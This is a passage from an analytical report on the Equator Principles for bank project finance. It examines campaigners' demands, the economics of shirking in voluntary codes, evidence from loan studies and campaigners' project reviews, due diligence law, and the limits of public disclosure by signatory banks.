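The table lists the campaigners' main demands since 2003, each dated by an early public statement. Some campaigners may have raised them earlier.

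| Demand | Date | Outcome by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover all of a bank's business | January 2003 | Partly granted: some corporate loans and bridge loans since 2013; bonds remain outside |
| Cover smaller projects | June 2004 | Partly granted: the threshold fell to US$10 million in 2006 |
| Annual public reports from every bank | January 2003 | Partly granted in 2006, with minimum contents |
| A community's right to refuse a project | January 2003 | Partly granted: a consultant evaluates Indigenous consent, but banks may accept a deviation |
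| No-go areas and banned activities | January 2003 | Refused |
| An independent channel for complaints about banks | June 2004 | Refused, after a promise in 2019 to consider it |
| The IFC's standards in every country | 2018 | Partly granted: banks must consider them in Designated Countries but need not apply them |
| No finance for new fossil fuel projects | 2017 | Refused |
| Assessment of pandemic risk | 2020 | Refused as a new requirement |
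| No finance for projects in highly biodiverse areas | 2022 | Refused |

The banks have agreed to add steps to the process and extend it to more deals, but they have refused demands that would forbid a loan outright or let an outsider judge a bank's conduct. This fits the campaigners' view that the Principles govern how deals are prepared, though it also fits the banks' own description of the scheme.

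### The association's replies

The signatories generally answer that the Principles are a framework for managing risk, and that each bank decides which industries to finance. In the Equator Principles Association's *Open Response to BankTrack and Colleagues* (2022), its chair, Amit Puri, wrote that there were no plans to change this. He argued that the scheme does most good by keeping the widest possible membership. This is a serious argument, because a ban on coal could drive out banks in countries that still build coal plants, and the villagers near those plants might then lose the protection of the rules on resettlement and pollution. But the same reasoning would justify refusing any rule that enough members disliked.

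The association's more specific replies vary in strength. During the 2019 revision, Shift, a human rights organisation, recommended using the IFC's standards in every country. BSR advised against this, partly because local law in rich countries is often stricter than the IFC's standards, but it recommended requiring Performance Standard 7, on Indigenous peoples, everywhere. The association kept the distinction between countries and asked banks only to compare the consultation with Indigenous peoples against that standard. In 2022 it again cited the consultant's evaluation as its answer on consent.

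ERM, another consultancy, proposed covering corporate loans of at least US$50 million in which the bank's own share was at least US$25 million. The association adopted the first figure but raised the minimum for the bank's share to US$50 million. ERM's proposal would have covered the refinery loan described earlier, in which fifteen banks lent US$40 million each.

On climate, the association had more support from its advisers. BSR opposed requiring every project to align with the Paris Agreement, because a separate test for each project might conflict with the targets governments and companies were already setting. In 2022, BankTrack and 25 other organisations again asked for an end to fossil fuel finance, as BankTrack's *Equator Principles put on notice by CSOs to commit on climate, nature* (2022) reports. The association answered that an exclusion list was not the most appropriate way to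 deal with climate change. It said that the existing tools apply to every industry and that banks can set stricter limits of their own.

The same letter asked for new rules on nature and disease. The association replied that the IFC's biodiversity standard was adequate, and that IFC guidance already required developers to consider epidemics that might cross borders. It rejected BankTrack's claim that United Nations guidelines oblige it to run a complaints channel, and pointed to new tools for handling complaints at individual projects.

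It also said that it had no plans to update the Principles and had issued more than ten new or revised guidance documents since EP4. The consultancy Ramboll was then revising the association's advice on climate risk assessment, and the new version came out in May 2023. Greep had wanted banks to treat some projects as too risky to finance, but guidance cannot make them do that. A bank can record that a new gas terminal endangers the climate and still finance it. In November 2023 the association announced that a review of the Principles themselves would begin in 2024, but according to BankTrack, it had not published a timetable by July 2026.

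## The case for sanctions or law: why competitors who police themselves tend to shirk

Campaigners want the Principles to forbid more. Many economists and political scientists who study voluntary codes worry instead that nobody can catch and punish members that break the rules they have already accepted. They think a voluntary code can work, but usually only if somebody outside it can detect and punish violations.

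### A label that the members share

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) treats a voluntary code as a club. Members mainly have to behave better than the law requires, and in return they can use the club's good name. That name is valuable because customers, investors and campaigners would like to reward careful companies but cannot easily identify them. Outsiders have more reason to trust a club's rules than a company's own policy, because the company can quietly drop its policy but cannot change the club's rules alone.

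But outsiders usually can't see whether each member keeps the rules either. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe two ways companies can exploit this. A careless company has a strong reason to join, because membership makes it look like the careful ones (economists call this adverse selection). Any member can also keep the label without doing the work, which is shirking. The code may even make things worse by acting as a "smoke screen". Without it, each company would answer its critics in its own way, and the critics could learn from the differences.

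A fishing community that overfishes runs out of fish, so its members have a direct reason to police one another. King and Lenox point out that chemical companies share only a reputation. Pollution hurts them when the public blames them for it, and their trade association can protect them by changing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. Banks are in a similar position when a project harms people without threatening repayment.

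### An invented example: ten banks and one label

Suppose ten banks share a label worth £3 million a year to each of them. Keeping the rules costs each bank £1 million a year. Every bank that shirks cuts the label's value by £200,000 a year for each of the ten members, including itself, because its bad projects embarrass them all.

If all ten banks comply, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. A bank that shirks alone saves 1 and loses only 0.2, so it gets 2.8, while the other nine lose 1.8 between them. A bank gains 0.8 by shirking whatever the others do, so each has a reason to free-ride. If all ten do, the label is worth 3 − (10 × 0.2) = 1, and every bank gets 1 instead of 2.

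Now suppose the club expels any shirker it catches, and an expelled bank gets nothing. If the club catches a shirker with probability *p*, shirking pays 2.8 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is less than 2 only when *p* is above 1 − 2/2.8, or about 29%. Below that, the threat of expulsion will not deter a bank that looks only at its average return.

The rate also depends on how many other members are already shirking and getting away with it.

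| Other banks shirking | A complying bank gets | A shirking bank gets if nobody catches it | Detection rate needed to deter shirking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.8 | 29% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.8 | 44% |
| 9 | 0.2 | 1 | 80% |

Shirking makes the label worth less, which weakens the threat of expulsion, so a club that has let shirking spread needs much better detection than one that acts early. The threat is also weaker if a bank can profit outside the club. If an expelled bank could earn 1 from loans that the members turn down, the detection rate needed in the first row would rise from 29% to 44%.

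Heavier penalties can make up for poor detection only to a point. If the club catches one shirker in ten, the fine must exceed 8 to outweigh a gain of 0.8 from shirking. The label is worth only 3, so few banks would join on those terms.

The example treats all ten banks alike, but real members differ. King and Lenox argue that a company such as DuPont has so much at stake in its industry's reputation that it gains from behaving well even when others free-ride. In the example, a bank would comply without threat if it lost more than 1 in reputation from its own breach. This fits the founding of the Principles, when the most heavily criticized banks did most of the drafting.

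Potoski and Prakash list three "swords" against shirking: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. The Equator Principles have versions of the first two in the periodic bank review and the annual report. The sanction is de-listing, but a bank that reports and pays on time is unlikely to be de-listed, even if it approves a badly planned dam.

### Responsible Care

The best-known test of these ideas comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the whole industry rose from 40% in 1980 to 58% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

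The programme resembled the Equator Principles in several ways. The codes told companies which procedures to have, but let each company choose its own targets. Each member graded its own progress every year and sent the result to the association with its chief executive's signature. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

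King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the reports of toxic chemical releases that American law requires from factories. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's total with the amount expected from a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

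The firms that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in the same line of business. Adverse selection predicts this, although dirty firms also have the most to learn from such a programme. After 1990 members improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they are cautious about saying that the programme did harm.

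The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted public pressure onto companies outside it, which would have made joining a way to avoid that pressure.

The study's models explain only a small part of the variation between firms, and members may look dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully than others. Members may also have done better on things that emissions data do not cover, such as accidents. Even so, the result is evidence against the hope that peer pressure and shared learning are enough, because Responsible Care had plenty of both. The association held thousands of meetings a year at which leading companies could put pressure on slow ones.

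### What outside certification changed

The industry answered that the programme had since changed. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that by October 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member had to have independent auditors certify its management system.

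If poor detection had been the only problem, third-party certification should have helped. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

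The most likely explanation is that the auditors weren't checking whether emissions were low. They certify that a company has a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, so a plant with high emissions can pass. In the ten-bank example, a 29% detection rate deters shirking only if the inspectors detect the shirking itself, because an audit that finds missing paperwork will mostly lead companies to fix the paperwork.

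The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) that members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen 45% since 2017 and their hazardous air pollutants have risen 2%. These figures can't settle the matter because the report doesn't compare members with companies outside the programme.

Outside audits have a better record elsewhere. ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, and a facility must pass an outside audit to be certified. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski (2006) found that certified facilities pollute less and obey environmental law better on average, though their later review calls the reduction in pollution modest. ISO 14001 also certifies procedures, so auditing procedures can do some good.

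The American nuclear industry is the strongest case for sanctions. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants on behalf of the companies that run them. Twice it gave its assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could then do its own inspection, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The industry also had other advantages, including few companies and little competition among them, so the threat of government action may not be the only reason its self-regulation worked.

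From this comparison, King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Competition law limits what a trade association can do to its members, and members might use penalties to hurt rivals. An outsider avoids both problems but has to know what each company is doing. King and Lenox add that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Project lending is one of them, because signatories name a project only with the client's consent. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that successful schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and often also on outside checks.

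### Laws that put similar duties on banks

A government can make the duty compulsory. China's banking regulator did so in its Green Credit Guidelines of 2012, which tell banks to assess their clients' environmental and social risks and to refuse credit to those that break the rules. For projects abroad, a bank must publicly promise to follow international norms. The regulator can hold a poor record against a bank when rating it or deciding whether to let it enter a new business, though how much this matters depends on how strictly the regulator checks.

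France's 2017 duty of vigilance law requires large companies to publish a plan that identifies and addresses serious risks to human rights and the environment from their own activities and their supply chains. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BNP Paribas lawsuit re fossil fuel investment filed in France*, an affected party can send a company a formal notice and, if the company has not complied within three months, ask a court to compel it. The Equator Principles give outsiders no such power over a bank.

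Campaign groups brought two cases against BNP Paribas, one of Europe's largest banks, under this law in February 2023. In one case, Notre Affaire à Tous, Les Amis de la Terre and Oxfam France accuse the bank of financing oil and gas expansion. The other, by Notre Affaire à Tous and the Brazilian group Comissão Pastoral da Terra, concerns loans to businesses that the groups link to deforestation and human rights abuses in the Amazon. Both cases were still pending in the spring of 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Notre Affaire à Tous Les Amis de la Terre, and Oxfam France* and Simmons & Simmons' *French Duty of Vigilance*.

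A judgment against the oil company TotalEnergies gives some idea of what the campaigners could win. On 25 June 2026 a Paris court held that the company's plan was incomplete because it ignored the emissions from customers burning its oil and gas, and gave it six months to add them. *Paris court gives French oil company TotalEnergies 6 months* (Quell and Corbet, 2026) reports that this was the first time a court had applied the law to climate change. The court refused the campaigners' request that it order the company to cut oil production by 37% and gas production by 25% by 2030. It held that judges may check whether a plan meets the law but may not prescribe particular cuts, according to Columbia Law School's *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy*. TotalEnergies has appealed, Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) notes.

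The reasoning could help the campaigners against BNP Paribas, because a bank's effect on the climate also comes almost entirely through its customers. But the court ordered a better plan and did not restrict production, so French law may have the same weakness that campaigners see in the Principles. The law is also slow. The TotalEnergies case began in 2020 and took six years to reach a first judgment, by which time the developer of the invented dam could have finished building.

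The European Union's due diligence directive of 2024 requires very large companies to find and address harm in their own operations and in parts of their business chains, but it leaves out lending. A bank has to look into suppliers such as its office cleaners, but not into borrowers such as the developer of a dam it finances. The 2024 text required the European Commission to reconsider this exclusion within two years. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping that review, and the amendments that became law in 2026 kept lending outside the directive. They also narrowed it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. No company has to comply with the directive yet.

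### Strengthening the Principles, and who would leave

Some scholars would rather repair the scheme than replace it. The business ethicist Manuel Wörsdörfer, who has written about the Principles for more than a decade, has argued for better monitoring and enforcement. Research on other codes suggests that this would require an independent reviewer who could examine individual loans, hear complaints about them and publish findings. The association would also have to de-list banks for serious breaches. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative, an American industry code, has a board of 18 outside experts to review it. But a reviewer of the Principles would need access to confidential loan files, which the banks have resisted giving from the start.

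The usual objection to stricter rules is that they drive members out, as the association's chair argued in 2022. Potoski and Prakash accept that there is a trade-off, and Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, call it a tension inherent in all clubs. A code's total effect is the number of members multiplied by the average improvement in each. If a stricter version of the Principles tripled the average bank's improvement but three-quarters of the banks left, it would achieve less than the current one.

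This calculation assumes that the banks that leave are as careful as the ones that stay. If the shirkers leave, the club loses little and the label regains its value. In the ten-bank example, a complying bank gets 1 when five members shirk, and would get 2 again if all five left. The objection is stronger when the departing banks were complying, or when so many leave that a developer can easily find a full syndicate without signatories. Several large American banks have left since 2024 even though the rules had not become stricter, so mild rules do not guarantee that members stay.

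Tiers might ease the problem. LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings, has four levels, from Certified to Platinum, so that builders can choose how much to take on. The Principles could keep their present terms as the lowest level and add a higher one for banks that accept independent checks on their loans. Outsiders could then tell the two groups apart, which they can't do from the present list. Banks that fear the higher level will become compulsory would need some assurance that it won't. Potoski and Prakash note that companies hesitate to join a code whose rules may tighten once leaving has become difficult, and they suggest requiring a large majority for any change, as the Principles already do.

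A law removes the choice to leave, but only for the banks it covers. If French courts eventually made BNP Paribas refuse certain pipelines, a developer could take one to a lender in a country with no such law, much as the Venezuelan oil project went to ABN AMRO's American rival.

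## Does signing change what banks finance?

The Equator Principles Association claims that applying the Principles brings "reduced negative impacts, reduced credit risk and better financial performance". Researchers have tested the financial claims several times. The evidence on harm comes mostly from campaigners, and none of the main studies measures whether signing reduced it.

### Why a simple comparison can mislead

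If signatories finance cleaner projects than other banks, signing may have made them stricter, or banks that were already strict may have been the ones that signed, which economists call selection. Wright (2011), in *Global Banks, the Environment, and Human Rights*, found that many early signatories already met many of the requirements when they joined, so selection is a serious possibility.

Suppose 10 of every 100 projects financed by careful banks do serious damage, compared with 25 of every 100 financed by other lenders. The careful banks then sign the Principles, and five years later the figures are 8 and 23. Both groups improved by 2, perhaps because governments tightened their laws, so signing had no effect in this example. It would still look useful to a researcher who only compared signatories with other lenders (15 fewer damaging projects per 100) or with their own past (2 fewer).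 The researcher has to compare the change at signatories with the change at other banks over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences.

Even this method can understate the effect of signing when banks lend together. If one signatory gets its conditions into a shared loan, the other lenders' records improve too. Wright reports claims that some arrangers outside the scheme write the Principles into their loans to attract signatories, which would have the same result. The method can also overstate the effect if signatories turn down the worst projects and other banks finance them, because the signatories' records improve but the projects still do the same harm.

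Some effects of signing leave no record, because a developer that expects a refusal may redesign its mine or never apply for the loan. But banks often join a project after the developer has chosen the site, scale and technology, which limits how much they can change.

A convincing test would therefore compare projects of similar type and size in similar countries, some with lenders that later signed and some with lenders that never did. It would measure results at the sites, such as families rehoused or tonnes of waste spilled, before and after the signing dates. It would also follow rejected projects to see whether someone else financed them. Contreras and colleagues noted in 2019 that no study had shown whether the Principles had advanced sustainable development. The loan studies published since then measure interest rates, contract terms and company ratings.

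### How signatories differ from other banks

Scholtens and Dam (2007), in *Banking on the equator*, compared banks that had signed with banks that had not. Signatories were significantly larger and had significantly different social, ethical and environmental policies, but most of the other characteristics examined did not differ. Shareholders did not react badly when a bank announced that it was signing. Scholtens and Dam concluded that banks sign to signal responsible conduct.

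They also rejected the view that signing is "merely window dressing" (quoted in Deshpande, *Equator Principles*), because signing has at least some costs and many project lenders stay out. Neither reason is strong. Window dressing has costs too, so the cost of signing would have to be high enough to deter a bank that does not intend to change. And if the label is useful mainly to large banks that campaigners watch, many smaller lenders would probably stay out whether or not signing changes anyone's conduct. The difference in policies doesn't settle the matter either, because the banks with better policies may have had them before they signed.

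Signatories also differ. *Banking on responsibility* (2005), a survey of the first 28 signatories by the law firm Freshfields, sorted them into a "vanguard" of four banks that had led the drafting, a strongly committed "chasing pack", "solid citizens" who contributed without leading, and free-riders who had done little more than announce on their websites that they had signed. Freshfields did not say how many banks were in each of the last three groups. If there were many free-riders, an average across all signatories would understate how much signing changed the banks that took it seriously.

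A later study by Eisenbach, Schiereck and colleagues (2014), *Sustainable Project Finance, the Adoption of the Equator Principles and Shareholder Value*, examined how investors reacted when banks adopted the Principles. It used an event study, which estimates how a bank's shares would have moved on a given day without the news and attributes the rest of the movement to the news. Shares rose by more than expected, which the researchers took as support for the idea that signing protects a bank's reputation. But investors would be pleased whether they expected the bank to avoid bad projects or only expected campaigners to leave it alone, so the rise in share price doesn't show which they expected.

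Eisenbach and colleagues also found that signatories gained market share in project finance. This counts against the founders' fear that a careful bank loses deals, although a bank that plans to expand its project lending has more reason to sign. They found no evidence that syndicates exclude banks that have not signed. So a lender that ignores the Principles does not seem to lose its place in shared loans, and a developer that wants easier terms still has banks to approach.

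### Loans before and after four American banks signed

The most careful before-and-after study, by Amiram and colleagues, covers 17,643 loans to American companies from 2001 to 2007. Four of the largest American banks signed in that period: Citigroup in June 2003, Bank of America in April 2004, Wells Fargo in July 2005 and J.P. Morgan in December 2006. For each signing, the researchers matched the bank's loans with loans from banks that had not signed, made in the same year to borrowers in the same industry with similar credit standing. They then compared how the two sets of loans changed.

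Interest rates at the signatories fell by about 45 basis points (0.45 percentage points) more than at the other banks. This is about a fifth of the average margin borrowers paid over the benchmark rate, and would save the borrower about US$1.4 million a year on the average loan of US$302 million. The two groups' trends did not differ significantly before the signings, which makes it less likely that the fall had already begun for some other reason.

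Amiram and colleagues argue that stricter environmental terms made the loans safer and that competition forced banks to pass on the saving. They support this by showing that the fall was larger at lenders with recent experience of project finance and in states with more competitive loan markets. They also tested for selection among borrowers, since cleaner companies might have moved to the signatories. When they compared each company with itself, the fall shrank to 20 basis points and was only weakly significant. The fall was 35 basis points among companies that borrowed from the same bank before and after it signed. Some of the original 45 basis points therefore probably reflects a change in who was borrowing.

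The best available evidence that signing changes what a bank asks for comes from loan contracts, which the researchers could read for 1,340 of the loans. The share with at least one environmental clause rose by 19 percentage points more at signatories than at other banks, and the environmental text grew by 164 words more, against an average length of 256. Clauses that make the borrower clean up pollution, report problems or hire an outside auditor became more common. For example, Bank of America's contract with NCI Building Systems had few environmental provisions before the bank signed, and its later contract added duties to disclose and to act.

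The evidence that the banks enforced these clauses is weaker. The study found that after banks signed, environmental clauses in their loans became more strongly linked to renegotiation and early termination, relative to other banks. Each figure in the table, calculated from the study's coefficients, is the percentage-point difference between loans with an environmental clause and loans without one.

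| Outcome | Signatories, before signing | Signatories, after signing | Other banks, before the same date | Other banks, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renegotiated within three years | −14 | +8 | +27 | +10 |
| Terminated early | +7 | +10 | +8 | −13 |

After signing, the gap in renegotiation between loans with and without a clause was about the same at signatories as at other banks. The signatories' gap changed a lot only because it had started unusually low. Their gap in terminations hardly changed, and most of the effect there comes from a fall in the gap at other banks. The data also do not show why loans were renegotiated, so a renegotiation because the company had found a cheaper loan would count the same as one over a chemical spill.

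Finally, the study compared environmental ratings for the 3,042 loans whose borrowers had them. In the year after the loan, companies that borrowed from signatories scored about 8 points higher on emissions, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the trend at other banks would suggest. The score reflects a company's commitment to cutting emissions and its efficiency in cutting them, not the tonnes it emits. The researchers did not report repeating their company-by-company check on these scores, so cleaner companies switching to signatories could explain part of the gain.

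All of these loans were ordinary corporate loans, and the Principles then covered only project finance. The results therefore concern a side effect, in which banks applied what they had learned from financing dams and pipelines to the rest of their lending. Citigroup stated that its environmental rules for corporate loans above US$50 million derived largely from the Principles, which supports this reading. But the Rainforest Action Network had been campaigning against Citigroup before it signed. The campaign could have produced both the signature and the stricter contracts, and a comparison with banks that had not faced such a campaign cannot separate its effect from that of signing. The study also covers borrowers under American environmental law, so it does not show what happens to villagers beside a mine in a country with weak laws, where the Principles are supposed to matter most.

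In *Does it pay to be Green?*, Power and Tandja-M. (2025) studied international project loans, the market the banks wrote the Principles for. Borrowers from signatories again paid lower interest rates, and their loans attracted more lenders and more support from government-owned multilateral development banks. But Power and Tandja-M. estimated that other companies would not get lower rates if a new policy pushed them towards these banks. The discount seems to go to borrowers that already wanted a careful lender, perhaps because investors learn something about a borrower from that choice. A law that made every lender follow the Principles might still protect people near the projects, but its supporters shouldn't promise developers cheaper loans.

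### What campaigners found at the projects

According to the Law Gazette, BankTrack spent 18 months monitoring how banks and their clients carried out Principle 5, on consulting the people affected by projects, and Principle 6, on handling their complaints. BankTrack's *Trust Us, We're Equator Banks*, published in two parts in 2020, gives the results.

The first part covers 37 projects that signatories had financed. BankTrack concentrated on oil, gas, mining and hydropower, where the risks are high, so the sample does not represent signatories' lending as a whole. For each project, BankTrack looked for evidence of a consultation process and a grievance mechanism.

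| Evidence BankTrack found | Projects | Share of the 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Both a consultation process and a grievance mechanism | 13 | 35% |
| Only one of them | 8 | 22% |
| Neither | 16 | 43% |

Some of the 24 projects for which BankTrack found no evidence of one or both processes may still have followed the rules. BankTrack reported at the time that when it sent banks its initial findings, several insisted that the processes existed but could not provide evidence, in some cases because of client confidentiality. The share of the 37 projects that lacked at least one process could therefore be anywhere from zero, if every bank was right, to 65%, if processes existed only where BankTrack found evidence of them.

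Still, missing evidence is more worrying for a complaints channel than for a pollution test that a company keeps in its files, because a complaints channel works only if the people who need it know about it. An outsider's failure to find one is not conclusive, since residents may have learned of it from a notice in a village hall that was never posted online. But a bank that has checked its client's complaints channel ought to be able to describe it without revealing anything commercially sensitive.

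The second part of the study examined how well these processes worked at nine projects. According to BankTrack, communities reported that consultation was unsatisfactory and that they could not get redress. This evidence is more direct because it comes from the people the rules are meant to help. But nine projects are too few to give a rate, and people unhappy about a project have more reason to talk to a campaign group than people content with it.

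BankTrack has also published detailed assessments of four projects against the Principles and the standards behind them: the Rampal coal plant in Bangladesh, the Cirebon 2 coal plant in Indonesia, the Trans-Adriatic gas pipeline through Greece, Albania and Italy, and the East African Crude Oil Pipeline in Uganda and Tanzania. BankTrack concluded that all four failed to meet the minimum social and environmental standards. It wrote the East African assessment, published in July 2022, with the Ugandan group AFIEGO and Inclusive Development International, which supports communities affected by investment projects.

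An assessment like this is stronger than a search for missing documents, because a reader can check each alleged breach against the text of a standard. But BankTrack concentrates on projects it objects to, and Wright observed that its website has much more information about bad cases than good ones, so four failures are weak evidence of how often signatories' projects fail.

The loan studies and BankTrack's work are compatible, because a bank can add a page of environmental clauses to its contracts while the developer holds a consultation that nobody nearby considers fair. The loan studies compare signatories with other banks, so they are better evidence about the effect of signing. For judging whether signing is enough, BankTrack's work is more useful, since even one well-documented breach at a financed project disproves the idea that a bank's signature guarantees compliance. It can't show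 that signing changes nothing, because the same projects might have been worse with other lenders.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as success. Lenders presented the pipeline from Azerbaijan to Turkey as a model for the Principles, citing its long impact studies, many meetings with affected groups and strict safeguards. BankTrack's members criticised its safety, its resettlement plans and the quality of those studies. After it opened in 2006, the pipeline had several oil spills that critics blamed on poor safety monitoring. The project would probably score highly if a researcher counted completed procedures, but not if they counted spills.

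### Refusing a project or changing it

Bankers often say that the Principles work by changing projects before they become public. In GlobalCapital's *Banks out to prove sustainability is a central pillar of their principles*, a representative of the Swedish bank SEB said that the bank sometimes refuses outright but more typically persuades the client, and that "just raising the issue" often shows a client that it needs to do something. An ING banker said that meeting the standards was almost a "must" for access to international finance, as there were then 79 signatories. If the Principles do change projects this early, loan records would miss much of the effect, because a loan to an improved project looks like any other. But the bankers have an interest in making this claim, and they gave no numbers that anyone could check.

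Academic interviews have revealed more about banks' motives than about the projects they finance. Saeudy, Atkins and Barone (2022), in *Interpreting banks' sustainability initiatives as reputational risk management*, interviewed representatives of leading banks in Britain and found that initiatives such as the Principles were linked to protecting the bank's reputation. A bank with this motive has more reason to improve the projects that campaigners are watching than to spend time on an obscure quarry that could do as much harm to the people living nearby.

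The Orion pulp mill, near the border between Uruguay and Argentina, is one of the few projects on which the public can compare two signatories' decisions. An Argentine campaign group argued that the mill broke the Principles. The Dutch bank ING withdrew, reportedly because it agreed, though it was also under intense public pressure. The French bank Calyon stayed, arguing that the Principles did not apply because its loan was not strictly project finance. Wright reports another case in which two German banks, HVB and Dresdner, disagreed about whether an African mine complied. So even when one signatory refuses a loan under the Principles, another may read them differently and lend.

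A lender's willingness to walk away also matters after it has signed the loan. Sarro's *Do Lenders Make Effective Regulators?* (2012) argues that banks are well placed to set standards and monitor borrowers but badly placed to enforce the standards, because they want the project finished. A threat to stop funding is hard to believe when an unfinished power plant earns nothing to repay the loan. Sarro suggests giving some of the enforcement to an ombudsman and making project companies pay for technical help to the host government's regulators. This is a legal argument about incentives and doesn't count what banks did, but it would explain how contracts could become stricter without projects improving much.

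Banks can also refuse a project and still finance the company behind it. Citigroup lent the mining group Vedanta Resources US$1.1 billion in 2007 to buy a majority stake in another mining company, and arranged a US$2 billion share issue for one of its subsidiaries. Several investors, including Norway's state pension fund, had already sold their Vedanta shares over its environmental record. Signatories including ABN AMRO and Crédit Lyonnais lent directly to Gazprom, the Russian gas company that took over the disputed Sakhalin II oil and gas project in 2007. The Principles did not apply because these were general corporate loans.

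Wright thought it impossible to judge whether banks used such loans to get around the rules, since a bank might also make them because of a long relationship with a large client. But by his account the Principles left out about 90% of most commercial banks' corporate lending, so a signatory could follow them on every project loan and change little about which companies it financed. The 2013 extension to some corporate loans only partly closed this gap.

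## Can outsiders see whether a bank has complied?

To check whether a bank kept its promise on a particular mine or dam, an outsider has to start with the bank's own disclosures. These usually show how many deals the bank closed under the Principles and how it graded them. They often name the projects too, but they hardly ever show whether a project met the standards.

### What a signatory must publish

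Principle 10 requires every signatory to report publicly at least once a year, and Annex B of EP4 sets the minimum contents. A deal enters the report once it reaches financial close, when the borrower has met all conditions for the first payment or the lenders have waived them. The Equator Principles Association asked for different details on each financial product.

| Product | Number of deals | Grade (A, B or C) | Industry and region | Designated Country or not | Whether a project review took place | Project names |
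|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project finance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Required, with exceptions |
| Corporate loan for a project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Encouraged |
| Refinancing or purchase of a project | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Required, with exceptions, if the original deal was project finance |
| Advice on project finance | Yes | Optional | Yes | No | Optional | No |
| Bridge loan | No | No | No | No | No | No |

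The headings in Annex B are broad. They cover five industries (mining, infrastructure, oil and gas, power, and others) and three regions, one of which is Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A coal plant and a wind farm both count as power. Banks need not give the size of any loan, so a US$15 million solar farm and a US$5 billion gas terminal each count as one deal.

The bank also has to describe how it applies the Principles, including who reviews deals, how that team is staffed, how it shares decisions with the bankers and senior managers, and how the Principles fit into its credit policies. This helps outsiders spot a bank with no specialists, but a bank can write a good description of a procedure that its staff ignore.

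For each project it names, the bank sends the scheme's office the name, the industry, the host country and the year of financial close, and the office publishes them. Unnamed projects are only counted in totals. The name is the most useful item because a campaigner who knows which bank financed which dam can look up the summary of the impact assessment that the borrower should have posted online, compare it with the IFC's standards, and talk to the people who live nearby.

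### Why many names are missing

Annex B lets a bank withhold a project's name if the client does not consent, if local law forbids publication, or if publication would expose the bank to extra liability in certain countries. When several signatories share a loan, the lead arranger or the agent should ask the client for consent on behalf of them all. If the developer of the invented dam refused, six banks would each report one Category A power project outside the Designated Countries, and a reader could not tell whether these were the same project.

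The Equator Principles website lists two more exceptions. A bank need not publish anything that could be financially or commercially sensitive for itself or its client, and a new signatory may leave out deal numbers and project names in its first year. Equator Principles' *Commerzbank AG (First Year Implementation)* shows that Commerzbank, which signed in April 2025, first reported on its policies and staff roles without giving deal figures. The first-year allowance seems reasonable, since a new signatory is still setting up its procedures. Client consent matters much more because it applies to every signatory every year.

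Banks vary a lot in how many of their deals they name. Equator Principles' *Société Générale (2024)* lists 54 of the French bank's 67 project finance deals by name (81%), and Equator Principles' *ABN Amro (2024)* lists 13 of 17 (76%). The South African bank Nedbank named none of its ten deals in 2023, which its *Equator Principles Report* attributes to non-disclosure agreements. Nedbank did publish the total value of those deals, US$911 million, which Annex B doesn't require.

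Clients' wishes probably don't explain all of this variation. In 2020 BankTrack looked at the 71 signatories that had reported at least one project finance deal in their latest reports. Eighteen had named fewer than half of their deals, and 11 of those had named none. From its discussions with banks, BankTrack concluded that some try harder than others to get clients' consent.

A lender that can require a developer to rehouse villagers could presumably also require it to let the bank publish the project's name. In 2018 the consultancy ERM advised the signatories to do this by writing the client's approval into the loan covenants. The Equator Principles Association adopted only part of ERM's advice on names. EP4 encourages banks to name corporate loans and tells syndicates to coordinate their requests for clients' consent, but clients can still refuse. BankTrack called the changes to reporting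 "small and rather weak".

The Equator Principles Association's *Activity Report 2022* provides the best scheme-wide evidence on how often banks name projects. Signatories reported 632 power deals that year, including corporate loans and refinancings, and named the project in 403 of them, or 64%. The share for project finance alone was probably higher, because banks have no duty to name corporate loans.

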